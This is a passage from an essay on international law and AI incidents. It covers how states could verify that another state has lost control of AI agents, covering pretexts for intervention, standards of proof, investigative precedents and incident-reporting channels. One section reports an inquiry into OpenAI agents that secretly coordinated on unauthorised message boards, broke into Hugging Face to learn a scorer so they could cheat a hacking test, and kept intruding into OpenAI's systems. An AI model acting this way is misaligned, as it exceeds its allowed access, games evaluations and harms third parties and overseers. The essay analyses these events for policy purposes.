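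He also cites statistics on military confrontations between a major and a minor power from 1816 to 1992. The probability of war was about 48 per cent if the dispute was over territory, but only 12 per cent if it was over the other state's government. He treats disputes over governments as the closest available match for humanitarian ones. A state that wants land but has to justify its actions on humanitarian grounds may therefore be less likely to end up at war. He acknowledges that these studies weren't designed to test his theory and that his inferences "remain speculative".

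Goodman's statistics are the weaker part of his case. Territorial disputes may lead to war more often because states care more about land, in which case giving a different justification would not make them care less. His point about public justification is more plausible, but it applies poorly to AI. Goodman does not regard the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a counterexample, because its supporters presented it mainly as a matter of security, and polls showed that few Americans would have backed it just to save Iraqis. A claim about an escaped AI would be a security claim too. Voters who believe that foreign agents may kill thousands of them will probably press their government to strike sooner, so the blowback would make war more likely. Any restraining effect would also have little time to work at stage 3, which lasts only days.

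Part of his argument still holds. If B announces that its only aim is to stop the agents in one building, everyone can see when it has done so, and its troops will have no excuse for staying. This is a good reason to require any intervening state to publish a precise aim. Doing so does not take a new exception, because Article 51 already obliges states to report acts of self-defence. As Goodman notes, the International Court of Justice said in the Nicaragua case that a failure to report may indicate that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

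### Warning signs

Outsiders can look for signs of a pretext without access to secret intelligence:

- B gathered its forces before the intrusion it complains of. Commercial satellites photographed Russian troops massing near Ukraine for months before the invasion. Preparations that begin after forty deaths are less suspicious.
- The force does not fit the aim. Stopping one data centre does not require tanks on the road to A's capital.
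- Nobody outside B's control can confirm the harm. A real blackout leaves hospital records and grieving families, and grid operators in connected countries may see it in their own measurements.
- B rejects a solution that would end the danger. In March 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector said that he needed months to finish his work in Iraq, and the invasion began within two weeks.
- B's reasons multiply after it has acted, as Russia's did when it added biological weapons to genocide.

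An honest government might show one of these signs. For example, B might reject A's offer because A had broken an earlier promise. But if B shows several of them, other states should withhold their support until B explains them.

A disguised attack would leave different traces from an accident. Agents that escaped by accident have no reason to spare A's allies or to strike just as A's army moves, so a pattern of targets that happens to suit A would be suspicious. The timing of A's warning also matters, but A may be silent because it hasn't noticed the intrusion. OpenAI took almost two months to discover its agent's intrusion in Australia, and nobody has suggested that it was hiding an American attack. Much stronger evidence would be that A knew about the intrusion and could have stopped it, but left the agents running until they had finished.

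## Who could verify that a state has lost control?

No international body has the job of finding out whether a state has lost control of an AI. If state B accused state A of this, the evidence would come from B's intelligence services, A's laboratory or whichever outsiders A chose to admit. Investigators have done comparable work on chemical weapons, nuclear programmes and a downed airliner, but they often had less access than they needed and finished too late to influence a decision to use force.

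### What an investigation would have to show

Four facts matter most:

- An AI caused the harm. B has much of this evidence in its own grid's control systems, but investigators would have to match it with the agents' records.
- Nobody directed the AI to cause it. Investigators would need the agents' instructions and the laboratory's internal messages. They could find an order, but they could never prove that there wasn't one.
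- The operators cannot stop it. The best evidence is to watch them try, because a laboratory could stage a failed shutdown in its logs.
- Where it runs. Network traffic and electricity use can point to a building but cannot rule out copies elsewhere.

B does not need all four facts for every legal ground. For example, whether anyone gave the agents an order is decisive if B claims that A used them as a weapon, but not if B pleads necessity.

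### The burden and standard of proof

At the International Court of Justice, a state that claims self-defence must prove that it suffered an armed attack and who was responsible. The United States could not do this in *Oil Platforms*. Mines found near the one that damaged its warship had serial numbers matching known Iranian mines, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

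The Court did not say how much proof would have been enough, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised it for that. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. Many lawyers think self-defence requires clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a bare probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An accusation that A disguised an attack as an accident should need stronger proof than a claim that A's laboratory lost control, because it alleges bad faith.

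The source of the evidence also matters. In the Congo case, the Court was cautious about material a party had prepared for the trial. It preferred accounts from people with direct knowledge, and gave particular weight to statements against the speaker's own side. An admission from a laboratory in A that it cannot stop its agents would therefore carry more weight than B's intelligence report. If A keeps the logs to itself, B can rely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain did over the Albanian minefield, but B still has the burden of proof.

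B could wait a long time for a ruling. The Court decided *Oil Platforms* sixteen years after the first American strike. Other governments would judge B much sooner, without a fixed standard.

### Five earlier models

Two of the closest models are investigations involving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. In 2015 the Security Council created the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After it closed, the OPCW's members created the Investigation and Identification Team in 2018 to do similar work. The other models are the UN inspectors in Iraq, the IAEA's nuclear inspections, and the criminal investigation into the missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people.

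| Investigators | Mandate | Access | Speed | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 2002–03 | Verify that Iraq had disarmed | Any site, without notice | Interim reports within two months, no final answer before the invasion | UN employees | No evidence of active weapons programmes in about 730 inspections |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–17 | Identify users of chemical weapons in Syria | Partial | Almost seven months for the attack on Khan Shaykhun | UN-appointed leaders, but the Council controlled the mandate | Blamed Syria and Islamic State |
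| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, from 2018 | Identify users of chemical weapons in Syria | Syria refused entry | Three years from the attacks of March 2017 to the first report | OPCW staff, and no member has a veto | Blamed the Syrian air force |
| IAEA inspections | Check that states do not divert nuclear material | Regular, by agreement, though a state can block it | Continuous at declared sites, years at disputed ones | International staff | The board can refer a state to the Security Council |
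| MH17 investigation | Find and prosecute those responsible | Delayed access to the crash site | Almost four years to identify the Russian unit, eight to a verdict | Police and prosecutors from five countries, including Ukraine | A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence |

The inspectors in Iraq had the strongest powers, and the threat of invasion gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, but even they could not rule out hidden weapons in under four months.

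The OPCW's team had to work from outside Syria. It used witnesses, samples, bomb fragments and flight information, and in April 2020 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah. The MH17 investigators traced the missile launcher's route from intercepted calls and from photographs and videos posted online. These methods would be less useful for investigating an attack by an AI. B's networks would preserve traces of the intrusion, but the agents' instructions would be on the laboratory's servers. If A refused entry, investigators might establish that the attack came from A, but they probably couldn't establish that nobody had ordered it.

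IAEA inspectors know a plant before anything goes wrong because they measure its nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. A similar record of the chips and models in A's laboratory would help investigators find where the agents were running. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly governed office would check the records and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

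Like Colin Kahl, Daley worries that inspections also expose a state's secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from technical experts. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. A and B would have to make the same kind of judgment about how much of the laboratory a foreign engineer may see.

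In October 2017, the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed three attempts in under four weeks to renew the mandate, which therefore expired in November. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. An AI inquiry would likewise be safer from a veto under a treaty body or the General Assembly, though it would lack the Security Council's power to order A to admit investigators.

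### The cyber attribution body that nobody built

In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organisation like the IAEA to investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. That year *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-funded RAND study by Davis and colleagues, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Experts from companies and universities would investigate major attacks and publish their findings for others to check. Governments would not be members, so that an accused state could not easily dismiss a finding as a rival's propaganda.

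No independent international body exists to determine which state was behind a cyberattack, probably because the states with the best evidence have little to gain from one. Their intelligence agencies do not want to reveal sources, and their ministers want to decide for themselves when to accuse another state. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Without such a body, governments have made accusations together, as they did over the NotPetya cyberattack. Technology companies may not be neutral either, since many sell to governments and some would be investigating attacks on their own products.

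The prospects for verification are slightly better with AI accidents, because the main evidence is in a laboratory's records rather than held by spies. A laboratory that ordered no attack also has a reason to let outsiders confirm that.

### The Hugging Face inquiries

The closest example so far is the inquiry at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The three published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

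The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its staff. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The researchers traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and estimated from it that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board.

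They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on this board, and that some 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat. Their original instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified vulnerability in each task, which is good evidence that no person ordered the attack. But other agents on the board had sent them requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions.

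The researchers could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask the company for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour.

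There was so much material that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but METR cannot rule out that it did, or that agents altered some records without leaving a trace.

The inquiry therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did and why, but very little about whether OpenAI could have stopped them. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access itself on 13 July. For B, the lack of evidence about OpenAI's control would be the most important gap, because a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether the operators are still in control.

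OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although the researchers could say if they thought something important was missing. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions. It deserves credit for its candour, but an air-accident investigator would not let the airline choose the dates or redact the report. The Decoder reports that METR wants deeper access for thorough inquiries, including being able to run every model involved and search training data.

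### When to alert other countries

No investigation can begin until somebody reports the incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it fall within an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did an AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leave the developer's systems without permission, or did the developer lose control?
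4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is that harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere?

Assessors use the answers to decide whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

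The third criterion is the most important for B, because a developer's loss of control would trigger escalation before anyone had confirmed harm. World Health Organization rules similarly require states to report any case of smallpox. Under this criterion, A would have to raise the alarm at stage 2, as soon as the laboratory found that it could not stop the agents, even if nobody had yet died. By contrast, the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI mostly require harm to have occurred first.

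The criteria still depend on someone recognising a loss of control. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado acknowledge that definitions for such incidents are incomplete and that the necessary data is scattered among companies and governments. Military exclusions are also a problem. The framework adopts them from existing rules, so assessors might discard the incident at stage 2 if A's army had been running the agents, even though the same patients in B would have died.

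### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on 25 September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the US statement uses President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement set a date for the channel to open or specified which incidents would require a message.

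In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. That would cover stage 1. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. B would then get no warning until stage 2. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents.

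Little seems to have come of the channel so far. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

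Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Similarly, the incident channel could deliver A's warning within minutes, but B would still have only A's word for what had happened.

### A quick finding and a full review

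B may have to decide within hours, but investigations usually take months or years. In April 2017, American missiles hit a Syrian airbase three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syria. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck Syria over a suspected chemical attack in Douma while OPCW inspectors were still arriving in the country. The OPCW did not attribute that attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023. Its conclusion matched what the three governments had said, but governments can also be wrong, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

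Air-accident investigators partly solve this problem by reporting twice. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one later. Less than eight weeks after the MH17 crash, Dutch investigators reported that objects from outside had pierced the aircraft. They identified the type of warhead in their final report, thirteen months later.

An AI emergency would need a much faster first report. States could keep a roster of engineers from several countries, arrange their visas in advance, and require laboratories to store copies of their logs where the agents cannot alter them. When either A or B raised the alarm, one small team would examine B's damaged systems. Another would go to the laboratory in A, watch the operators attempt a shutdown, and ask whether the authorities could cut the power. Within 24 hours the teams would classify each of the four facts as established,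 probable or unknown.

The provisional finding could change what B may do, although it would not assign blame or authorise force. B would have no reason to intervene if the shutdown worked, but it would have much better evidence for a plea of necessity if the engineers watched the shutdown fail and A had no other way to stop the agents.

A different group would then carry out a full review within about six months, so that nobody had to defend their own earlier finding. It would choose its own questions, run the models in isolation, interview staff and decide which secrets to leave out of its report. It would also check whether the facts B had relied on were true and recommend compensation if they were not.

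According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that narrower initial inquiries could provide basic facts sooner. But its work at OpenAI suggests that a quick inquiry could miss a lot. During their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one about which building the agents were in could lead B to bomb the wrong place. B's government might also treat "probable" as permission to strike, and a later correction would not undo the damage.

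Finding suitable engineers would be difficult too. Many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, which are concentrated in the United States and China. Engineers from a neutral country might be willing to help but have never worked with such a model. They would probably need AI to read the logs, and would then have to explain why they trusted that AI.

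The largest weakness is that A can refuse to let the team in. At stage 3 it has already rejected B's inspectors, and at stage 4 nobody may have clear authority to open the laboratory. A treaty could require A to admit a neutral team of engineers within twelve hours and, if A does not, let the team report on B's evidence alone. The team might confirm the damage and trace the attack to A, but it could not tell B whether the laboratory could still stop the attack.
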